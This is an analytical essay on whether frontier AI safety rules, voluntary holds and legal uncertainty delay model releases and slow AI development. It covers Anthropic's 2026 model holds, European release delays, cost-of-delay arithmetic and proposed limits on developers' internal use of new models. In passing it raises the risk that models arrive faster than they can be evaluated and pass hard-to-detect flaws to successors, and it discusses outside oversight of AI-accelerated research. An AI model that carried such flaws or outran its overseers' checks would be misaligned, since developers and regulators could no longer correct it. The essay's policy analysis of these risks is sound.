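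Scrutiny grew through the autumn, with California's subpoena and lawsuit and the European Commission's questions. Nolan reported that several safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared it was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day of its listing. Democrats had just won a House majority after promising to make AI regulation a priority, while President Trump had dismissed Amodei's September call to slow down. Critics, employees and the prospect of new laws may all have encouraged the November announcement, but the October prospectus shows that Anthropic had chosen the pretraining delay before the election.

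Anthropic's policies didn't require the delay either, if Calvin's criticism is right. He pointed to a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the company's promise to slow or stop on its own when it couldn't show that risks were under control. He also objected that Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law contains no binding provisions on internal use. If so, California could not fine Anthropic for dropping the 14-day wait. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone, and had written on thezvi that using outside evaluators was the only step it would take without its rivals. A month later Anthropic announced a delay and a waiting period that no rival had agreed to match.

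OpenAI published its own statement on the same day, promising never to build superintelligence rather than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. Tech Trenches noted that the statement set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so it doesn't delay anything yet.

### Longer than the law requires

No US frontier safety law makes a developer wait a fixed number of days before it releases a model, uses it internally or trains the next one. The longest period in any current American rule is the 30 days of voluntary government access in the June executive order. The Mythos hold lasted 2 to 3.5 times as long. Anthropic also delayed pretraining by six weeks, which is longer than the two-week framework deadline or the 20 business days of testing in the EU's Code of Practice.

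Supporters of regulation can fairly point out that companies have accepted longer waits than the law imposes and have kept growing. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, even though it held Mythos back from the public for most of that quarter. But a company chooses when to hold a model back and which model to hold, and it will tend to choose a hold that does it little harm. Voluntary holds therefore probably understate how much a rule imposing the same delay would hurt a single developer. On the other hand, a rule could hurt each developer less because it would also bind its rivals, whereas Google kept releasing models during Anthropic's six-week hold.

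A company can also abandon a delay it chose. If a rival pulled ahead in January, Anthropic could drop its wait the same day. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and Tech Trenches applied the remark to Amodei's own 14-day experiment, which has no published log and no announced outside check.

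## Does legal uncertainty delay releases more than the written rules?

In Europe, legal uncertainty has delayed releases more than the written rules have. Since 2023, several AI products have reached European users between one and eighteen months late while companies and regulators worked out, or argued over, how existing law applied to them. Nearly all of these delays involved data protection or competition law, and no frontier safety law has caused a comparable wait. A badly drafted safety law could still cause delays in the same way.

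### When waiting pays

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" but doesn't define the phrase. A company's lawyers can't be certain that a launch is legal, so they may advise waiting until more tests finish or a regulator answers a question. Their fees for a month of this work might come to a few hundred thousand dollars, which the company records as a compliance cost, but it doesn't record the sales it missed. Unless it had announced a launch date, outsiders wouldn't know about the delay.

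A company that cares only about money should keep delaying a release as long as the legal loss it expects to avoid exceeds the profit it gives up. If waiting lowers the probability of a legal loss L by q, and each week of delay reduces profit by P, the longest worthwhile wait is q × L ÷ P weeks.

For a company with sales of $65 billion a year, P is roughly $40 million to $200 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of the company's sales, and the AI Act's fine of 3% of turnover, $1.95 billion, equals about 11 days. But a delayed launch costs only the extra profit the new model would have earned, so avoiding the larger fine could justify waiting much longer than 11 days. The table assumes that waiting lowers the probability of each loss by ten percentage points.

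| Exposure | Size of the loss | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum penalty for one violation | $1 million | 5 to 25 minutes |
| AI Act fine, 3% of turnover | $1.95 billion | 1 to 5 weeks |
| EU data protection fine, 4% of turnover | $2.6 billion | 1 to 7 weeks |
| Damages after a disaster (hypothetical) | $10 billion | 5 to 25 weeks |
| Order withdrawing the model for 19 days | 19 days of the model's profit | 2 days |
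| Order withdrawing it for good, after a 12-month commercial life was expected | a year of the model's profit | 5 weeks |

A ten-point reduction is large, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If waiting lowers the probability by one point, every figure in the last column falls by 90%. For Anthropic's actual AI Act limit in 2026, about $138 million, a ten-point reduction would justify waiting only half a day to two and a half days.

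Damages and withdrawal orders are harder to plan for because no statute caps them. After the June order against Fable 5, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. He expected Anthropic and the government to clash again about six weeks later. No second order is publicly known, and Anthropic launched Opus 5 around then, so any chilling effect on Anthropic was brief. The table also understates what a withdrawal costs, because customers who built software on the model may not come back.

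Companies have more reason to delay a launch in Europe than to delay it everywhere, because the EU bases its fines on worldwide turnover, while a company that delays only in Europe loses only European profit. If Europe accounts for a quarter of sales, lowering the chance of an AI Act fine by ten percentage points would justify a European delay of 4 to 20 weeks, four times the delay in the table.

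A company also has little reason to delay a release unless waiting reduces its legal risk. If a court won't decide what "unreasonable" means for years, waiting another month barely changes that risk, and the company may as well launch. Spending the month on tests can help, because evidence of care is a defence against a negligence claim. Unclear law should therefore delay products most where a regulator can clarify the rules soon or stop a product quickly.

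### Products that reached Europe late

European data protection authorities can do both, which makes Europe the best place to test the rule.

| Product | Wait | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Offline for 28 days | Data protection |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | 64 days after launch in 180 other countries | Data protection |
| Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | 71 days | Unclear |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2023–25 | About 18 months after the US | Data protection |
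| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4, 2024–25 | Not licensed to EU companies at launch | Mainly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | 154 days | Competition law |
| Apple's new Siri, 2026 | No date | Competition law |
| Anthropic's most powerful model, 2026 | About three months | Unclear; US controls overlapped |

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Bard's delay was partly due to missing paperwork. In June 2023 Google told the Irish regulator, which supervises it for the whole EU, that it planned to launch Bard that week. The regulator replied that it hadn't received enough information about privacy risks, and Google launched on 13 July. Measured from the planned date, the delay was about a month, less than half of the 64 days.

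Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said that without local data it could offer only a second-rate assistant. The assistant it launched in Europe in March 2025 had not been trained on those posts. Meta could apparently have launched this version months earlier, so at least part of the delay was its own choice.

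Apple's case has less to do with uncertainty. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to let rivals' products work with its own. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports that Apple asked for an exemption of at least 18 months while it built a secure way for other assistants to connect, and that the Commission refused. Apple said assistants need access to nearly all of a user's messages. A Commission spokesman said the decision not to launch "is Apple's and Apple's only", since the law doesn't stop anyone from introducing a product. Both sides seem to know what the law requires, and Apple doesn't want to do it yet. Language work may also explain part of the earlier 154-day delay, because Apple released the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions worldwide the same day EU iPhones got the features.

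Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the frontier model with a reported European delay in 2026. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) appeared on 10 September, three months after the model's launch. The delay is weak evidence about the effect of EU law, because Anthropic's vetting of customers and US controls on foreign partners could explain much of it.

A larger count supports the impression that data protection matters most. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, compared 375 releases of large language models between June 2018 and May 2026. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?* reports that at least 11% arrived late or never in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release, the finding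 behind the headline of Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models.

Up to 89% of releases reached the EU on time. If every late release had been delayed 71 days, as the Claude 3 Opus app was, the average delay across all releases would have been about eight days. The true average could be higher, because some models were never released there.

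Britain adopted the EU's data protection law before leaving and has kept it almost unchanged, so British and EU users had similar written rules but different delays. GovAI researchers attribute the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to training and launching language models. This is the best available evidence that uncertainty adds delay beyond what the written rules cause. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of slow clarification, and the Digital Markets Act, which doesn't apply in Britain, may also explain some of the gap. The count ended in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, so it provides almost no evidence about frontier safety rules.

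### Meta and the Code of Practice

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

His first complaint seems odd at first, because the Code was supposed to reduce uncertainty. The Commission has endorsed it as a way to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, so signatories know which steps officials will look for. Meta has to show compliance another way and knows less about what officials will accept.

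Refusing to sign the Code can still make sense for Meta. The Code's duties after launch assume that a company can monitor its models, but Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models and can't easily monitor copies that strangers run on their own computers. Signing would also give the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check. No public evidence shows that refusing has delayed Meta's models. Its long European delays began before the Code existed, and Mark Zuckerberg attributed the 2026 delay of a Muse model to safety and security.

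The Code may encourage limited previews. Mondaq notes that official guidance suggests staged access and vetted users as ways to reduce systemic risk, and Anthropic released Mythos this way. A company that wanted to stay clearly within the law would have had a reason to do the same. But Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability as its reason and restricted access worldwide, so European law was at most a supporting motive.

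### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

Liability was disputed much more in California's debate over SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause critical harm, which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Lawmakers softened this to "reasonable care" that August. They also amended the bill so that the attorney general could not seek penalties until harm had occurred or was imminent, a change similar to one Anthropic had requested.

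Opponents, including investors and several prominent AI researchers, worried most about models that anyone can download. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified copy unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on further training. Opponents expected companies to stop releasing open models because a developer can't foresee what thousands of strangers will do with its model, even after testing it. Supporters answered that negligence law already lets victims sue a company that fails to take reasonable care.

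I find the supporters' point about the law persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer the point about behaviour. A company worries less about a vague duty that a private plaintiff might someday invoke than about the same duty enforced by a state attorney general with a specialised staff. The penalties were modest. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $100 million for a $1 billion run. By the decision rule, cutting the risk of that penalty by ten percentage points would justify a wait of eight hours to less than two days. Any longer delay would have come from the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, or from the threat of damages after a disaster.

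New York's RAISE Act drew similar criticism. Writing for the law firm BurgherGray before the March 2026 amendments, Eden objected in *New York's RAISE Act* that regulators would judge after the fact whether a safety plan was reasonable. He preferred a list of forbidden uses, though he admitted that lawmakers can't foresee every harmful one. He also questioned whether a test environment can reveal harms that appear only when millions of people use a model. If it can't, further testing lowers the legal risk only by improving the paperwork, and a company would gain little by delaying a launch to do it.

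Eden's other example is weaker because the start-up he imagined falls short of the law's revenue threshold. It has $30 million in capital and comes under the full law by spending $5 million to train a small model on a larger one's outputs, but he also reported that the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His complaint about incident reports is more practical, though it has no bearing on release dates. The 72-hour deadline often passes before a developer understands what happened, and he found no protection for an honest early report that turns out to be wrong.

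### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed public statement by a frontier developer about its legal risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that even an accident at another company could bring sweeping regulation. According to NDTV Profit, it also said that fast-changing AI laws create uncertainty about developing, launching and selling models. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if a dangerous ability was discovered after release.

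Much of Anthropic's IPO filing concerns retaliation rather than safety rules. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes warnings that the company's public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The company expects to keep speaking out anyway. It also lists as threats the possible return of export controls and the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release.

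Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has been just as unpredictable. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Retaliation of this kind slows sales of existing models, which is a separate loss from launching a new model late.

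Risk warnings in share-sale filings are poor evidence of how much the law delays releases. A company selling shares has to disclose what could go wrong, and shareholders could later sue over a risk it left out, so it has reason to list everything. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that such filings are mostly repetitious boilerplate, though he thought the important parts still matter. Anthropic warned about launching too early and, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, about failing to keep its models among the most advanced. Both warnings are reasonable, but together they don't show whether lawyers speed up or delay releases.

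How a company describes its losses also depends on its audience. Anthropic told a court that the government's campaign against it could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. It told investors that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That is under $350 million of the roughly $35 billion it earned in the year to September. Both statements can be true if most of the feared loss would come from private customers who are frightened off. But a company has to emphasize the damage when it asks a judge for urgent help, and would rather play it down when it sells shares.

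Companies negotiating with a regulator have another reason to exaggerate the delays its rules cause. Apple and Meta blamed European rules while asking officials to change or relax them, and a missing product puts pressure on those officials. Officials have an incentive to understate the delays, so the Commission's denial that its rules kept Siri out of Europe proves little.

### Would clearer rules shorten the wait?

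Two of the European cases suggest that clearer rules would shorten delays. On 12 April 2023, twelve days after ChatGPT went offline in Italy, the country's regulator published a list of conditions, including better privacy notices and a plan for checking users' ages. OpenAI restored the service 16 days later. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on how their rules apply to AI models. Meta welcomed the opinion, launched its assistant in Europe three months later and resumed its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. The timing is consistent with the opinion having helped, though the assistant didn't depend on those posts.

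Legal clarity helps only a company that is willing to meet the rule, and Apple wasn't ready to do what the Commission wanted with Siri.

A safe harbour goes further than a clear rule because it protects a company from penalties if it follows listed steps. In the decision rule, it removes most of the loss that remains at launch, so the company has little to gain by waiting. The Code of Practice provides some of this protection in Europe. But someone still bears the loss if the listed steps don't prevent a disaster. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. If the developer is protected as well, victims would bear most of the loss. Some of the delay that liability causes is also useful, since liability is meant to make a company hesitate when its model may be dangerous.

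Companies often propose a single federal standard that would override state laws, but the attempt to create one has so far added uncertainty. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a light federal approach, and Eden concluded that the RAISE Act's long-term future was in doubt. That doubt shouldn't delay a launch, because complying costs so little. Even doing all the work three times would cost about $8.4 million, less than the profit a company with $65 billion in sales would lose in a two-day delay. A developer would do better to comply with all three laws than to wait and see which survive.

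For the same reason, replacing these three laws with one federal law would save little time. Developers face larger legal risks from other sources, including negligence claims, the consumer-protection and nuisance law that California is using against OpenAI, and the Commerce Department's export powers. A federal law that overrode only the state safety laws would leave all of these risks in place. One that also blocked damages suits would reduce delays more, but critics could fairly say that it gives developers immunity rather than legal clarity.

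Foreign developers complicate the case for any American rule. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. Eden doubted that New York could enforce its law against a Chinese company with no US presence. The federal government could enforce a law more widely than a state could, because it can restrict imports and payments, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading a model published abroad.

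## Does a later release mean slower progress?

A late release slows progress on the next model only if work on that model depends on the release. The evidence suggests that in 2026 it mostly didn't, because developers kept training new models and used finished ones in their own research before releasing them. By rough estimates, delaying every new model by 30 days would slow a well-funded developer's research by about 1% if only its customers had to wait, and by 5% to 8% if its researchers had to wait too.

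### A model with three numbers

Suppose a developer finishes a new generation of models every T days, and a rule adds d days of waiting to each one. If only a share s of those days delays the next model, each generation takes T + s·d days, and the pace of development falls by a fraction s·d ÷ (T + s·d).

If model generations are 120 days apart and a quarter of a 30-day wait before release delays the next model, each generation takes 127.5 days and the pace falls by about 6%.

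| Share of the 30 days on the critical path (s) | Pace lost with generations 120 days apart | Pace lost with generations 45 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |

The last column is there because new generations may already come more often than every 120 days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August–September and September–October 2026. The three may not all count as new generations. But a fixed waiting period takes up a larger share of a faster schedule, so a rule that has a mild effect today could have a severe one later, even if the rule doesn't change.

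The loss to customers has to be calculated separately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can finish on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, customers who wait 30 days for a new model spend that time without one that can handle tasks about 1.19 times as long (two to the power of a quarter). If the new model could handle a ten-hour task, they would be using one that could handle a task of about 8.4 hours.

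If s is zero, that gap stays the same from one generation to the next, whereas any development delay accumulates. With s at 0.25, the developer is 30 days behind after four generations. With s at 1, it is 120 days behind, and its best model can do tasks only half as long as it otherwise could. For critics who fear that a country will fall behind its rivals, s therefore matters much more than d.

### What would slow the next model

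Testing uses chips and people that could otherwise work on the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among research, safety and customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing research gets, so halving the research share slows research by 29%. Doubling the safety share to 10% then slows research by about 5% if the extra computing comes from research, and doesn't slow it at all if it comes from customers. Gan chose the square root for the calculation, and nobody has measured the actual relationship well.

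Actual tests have used far less than that. The 700,000 GPU hours that OpenAI spent attacking GPT-5.6 were worth about $2 million, or roughly 0.2% of what Anthropic was spending each month on training, research and internal use. By Gan's square-root rule, losing that share of computing for a month would set research back by less than an hour.

Staff time probably matters more, since a developer can't rent experienced researchers by the hour. If a twentieth of the research team spent all 30 days on tests and officials' questions, and the rest could not cover for them, the next model would be delayed by a day and a half. Then s would be 0.05 and the pace would slow by about 1%. The one-twentieth share is a guess. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety work shows that a company can divert more people when it thinks the problem is serious.

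A developer also learns from its customers, who find faults and show which tasks matter. A limited preview provides some of this feedback, and a few dozen companies that use the model in their own software may report more useful faults in a week than millions of casual users. No one has published a measure of how much the missing feedback slows development. The effect could be large for products that depend on what ordinary people type, such as a personal assistant.

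A ban on the developer's own use of the model would slow progress much more than a later release would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for a rough estimate. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over 16 points of improvement on Epoch AI's capabilities index and got about 9% more research productivity per point.

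The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so models 120 days apart differ by about five points. If each point raises researchers' output by 9%, researchers who had to go back to the previous model would get about 35% less done. A 30-day ban on using the new model would then delay progress by ten and a half days and slow the pace by 8%. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model for capabilities research would delay progress by about five days and slow the pace by 4%.

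Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is self-reported. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At twofold, the 30-day ban delays the next model by about six days and slows the pace of development by 5%. Even these figures hold only if people's work is the only thing limiting how soon the next model is ready. If the team is waiting for chips or for a training run to finish, a slower assistant delays it less.

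If the White House's unpublished framework does keep research staff from using a new model during the 30 days the government has it, the framework slows development more than any other current American rule, even though it is voluntary.

### What developers do with models they haven't released

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got a model of its class. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's amended prospectus, reports that in April 2026, midway through that period, the value of Claude use inside Anthropic at customer prices passed the company's monthly spending on personnel, excluding stock awards. Also in April, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the model did better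 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. While the hold kept Mythos from customers, Anthropic's researchers were relying on it more than on any earlier model.

OpenAI has been doing the same. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July, it said the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. On 6 October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, and warned that results not checked by computer might contain errors. The manuscripts are evidence of how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are, but they don't measure how much those models speed up work on the next one, because proving theorems is different from training an AI.

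Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next" and that this continuously accelerates its development. The value of its internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, compared with the more than 80% that Fortune (2026) reported in June. Mowshowitz, writing for thezvi, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to complete this loop, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it can't.

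A company selling shares has a strong incentive to present its spending on itself as an investment that compounds. The 250-fold figure measures how much the staff used Claude, which is weak evidence of how much they gained from it. The amount of code they wrote is also a poor measure. When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code as in earlier years. By the third quarter, they were each contributing more than 45 times as much as in 2024. If research had sped up in proportion, the change would have been obvious.

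Anthropic has also tried to rate its research directly, using its own models as raters. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. An increase that large in six months suggests a real change, but the 26% depends on how the raters distinguished leading a task from helping with it.

The closest thing to an outside check is the estimate METR published in November after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to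 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. People were still in charge and used the models mostly as assistants.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains redactions, so readers have to take much of it on trust. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, and said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

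Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that in August the company told the public its research was not yet twice as fast, while its private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. METR's reviewers wrote in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

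The timing of the speedup is more informative about delay than the exact multiple. Anthropic sped up during the year in which it kept Mythos from the public for two to four months, lost Fable 5 for 19 days and paused some of its training for several weeks. It also finished Models 3 and 4 while Model 2 was still unreleased, so it did not have to release one model before finishing the next. Anthropic might have gone faster without the interruptions, particularly the training pause, but METR's range is far too wide to tell.

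### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

If better models speed up the research that produces better models, a short delay could in principle grow into a long one. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, work out when that would happen. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing to train a model of a given ability. They multiply together the strengths of the three links in the feedback loop. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the developer adds no more people or chips.

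Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency, a return to research of about 1. A gain of about 15% in efficiency raises ability by one point on the Epoch index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes researchers at least 15% more effective, since that is enough to earn the next point. The best available figure is the 9% already mentioned, which makes the product of the links about 0.6.

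The product affects how long a delay lasts. If it is below 1, a developer that loses two weeks gradually makes them up, because the discoveries it postponed are still there and are easier than later ones. The delay grows if the product is above 1, because a weaker model finds the next improvement more slowly. A 14-day wait that sets a developer back about five days at present would then eventually set it back by more than five.

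Cunningham and colleagues treat the 9% as a rough estimate. It is an average over a period when coding agents went from barely useful to central, so the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. Their figures for efficiency and effort date mostly from before OpenAI's 100-fold rise in internal use. They also note that the loop might weaken if research needs more chips for experiments, if good training data runs short, or if AI gets much better at tasks with easily checked answers but not at the rest.

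Later evidence weakly suggests a higher return. The Indian Express reported that in October, Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the two models were less than five index points apart, the doubling would put the return above the 15% threshold. METR gave these polls very little weight, because staff answered them quickly and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

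A delay would slow progress most in the same period when the case for it is strongest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes Anthropic's warning that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that a model could pass on hard-to-detect flaws to its successors. Requiring developers to wait before using a model internally is one of the few rules that would address this problem. Delaying the release does little, because by then the developer has been using the model for weeks.

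### What the overall trend can and can't show

If safety rules and holds were slowing AI substantially, the overall trend would probably show it. GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch had measured about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, and in a later calculation 14 points a year since September 2024. So progress was about as fast as before in a period that included California's law, the long hold on Mythos and the government's two interventions in June.

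The comparison provides evidence against only very large effects. A 6% slowdown would take about one point a year off the index, the same as the difference between Epoch's two estimates. A single 30-day release delay lowers the best public score by about 1.2 points until the model comes out, and then the effect disappears from the data.

The index could miss a larger slowdown if underlying progress sped up at the same time. If AI research tools would have raised progress to 20 points a year, an observed 16 points would mean that rules and holds had removed a fifth of it, which is the worst case in the table above for generations 120 days apart. METR's finding suggests that the underlying pace did rise. The index can't separate the two effects, because no other set of frontier developers went through the same year without the holds.

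The index also scores mostly public models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed except for a jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only once METR adds the internal models. The estimate was 1.7 times without them, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and is 1.9 times with them.

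If holds were delaying releases but not development, the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells would widen. But the gap would also widen if the latest internal models had improved quickly and companies had not yet had time to release them. METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look like more of an acceleration than it is.

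### Does progress depend on release?

Many critics of delay would reject the distinction between releasing a model and making progress. They argue that sales pay for the chips that train the next model, and that an AI nobody can use has not improved anyone's life. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in their fuller model, in which better AI systems bring in revenue that buys the computing to make still better ones. They warn that if scaling up computing stays important, even minor frictions in deployment will slow it.

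Anthropic's chip purchases in 2026 depend only loosely on its sales. By thezvi's account of the prospectus, it had used less than a tenth of the $141.1 billion it had raised by the end of June. A 30-day delay would have cost it at most about $0.9 billion in profit, taking its third-quarter operating loss to about $1.4 billion. That loss would have been unpleasant but no reason to cancel a training run.

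Critics reply that investors provide the money because they expect the sales, and Cunningham and colleagues say the same of AI companies' budgets in general. To calculate an upper limit on this effect, suppose research spending followed revenue exactly, revenue grew 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, and new releases caused all of the growth. Making every release 30 days late would then keep revenue, and therefore research computing, about 12% lower than otherwise. Under Gan's square-root relationship, research would be about 6% slower. Anthropic is far below that limit because of its cash, but a smaller developer that buys next year's chips with this year's sales could be close to it.

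Holding a model back can even free computing for research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, customers and internal use. A popular new model shifts chips to serving customers, so postponing its release can leave more for research. If research got 5% more computing, it would go about 2.5% faster. The effect can't be large, since on Gan's reading of the accounts at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending already goes to things other than paying customers.

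The critics' argument about benefits is harder to answer. If progress means what people can do with AI, a 30-day hold by definition delays it by up to 30 days for everyone who would have used the model at once, whatever happens in the laboratory. Lost sales understate what users lose. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimating that consumers get much more value from AI chatbots than the companies earn from them.

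The effect of a month's delay depends on how quickly people would have started using the model. The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in three years. A delay matters less to those firms than to a software company that switches to a new model on the day it appears, or to a customer who wants a lower price. Input for Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens (word fragments), down from $10, and the model answered 30% faster, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*.

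Limited previews provide some of a model's benefits before its public release. Denar.mk reports that selected partners had Fable 5.2 for some time before its release in November. According to Anthropic, by the release the model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics and produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On the day of the release, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence published a proof about the limits of quantum computing and credited a non-public Anthropic model. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that this was Fable 5.2. Mathematicians the company hadn't selected had to wait. This kind of delay mostly affects the public and has very little effect on the developer and its partners, which may be one reason developers accept release delays more readily than limits on their own use.

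## How much delay would the rules now proposed impose?

Limits on how a developer may use a new model internally would slow AI development more than any other rule now under discussion. The rest would mostly add paperwork or delay a finished model's release by a few weeks while work on its successor continued. Requiring a leading developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one would slow it by perhaps 9% to 15%, and by a third at most. Restricting its researchers to models at least nine months old might slow it by around 40%.

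None of these rules is in force, and the strictest have so far appeared only in essays and blog posts. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Proposed rule | What it would hold back | Fixed wait | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal transparency law in place of the state laws | Nothing, once the documents are ready | None | The developer | Draft bill |
| Duty to publish small research models | Nothing | None | The developer | Proposal |
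| Compulsory outside tests | Release, and possibly training | None set | Outside testers, with a government power to block | Anthropic's outlines of June and November 2026 |
| Release licence | Release | None set | Officials | White House adviser's suggestion, 2026 |
| Minimum test period before internal use | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Lawmakers set the days and an auditor starts the clock | Blog post, November 2026 |
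| Wait before a new model helps improve later ones | Research on more capable models | 60 to 90 days | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | Amodei's outline, November 2026 |
| AI research only with older models | Newer models' help with research | About nine months | Government, through auditors | Tentative proposal, August 2026 |
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | Computing for capability research | None | Government, through auditors | Tentative proposal, August 2026 |

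### Documents and small models

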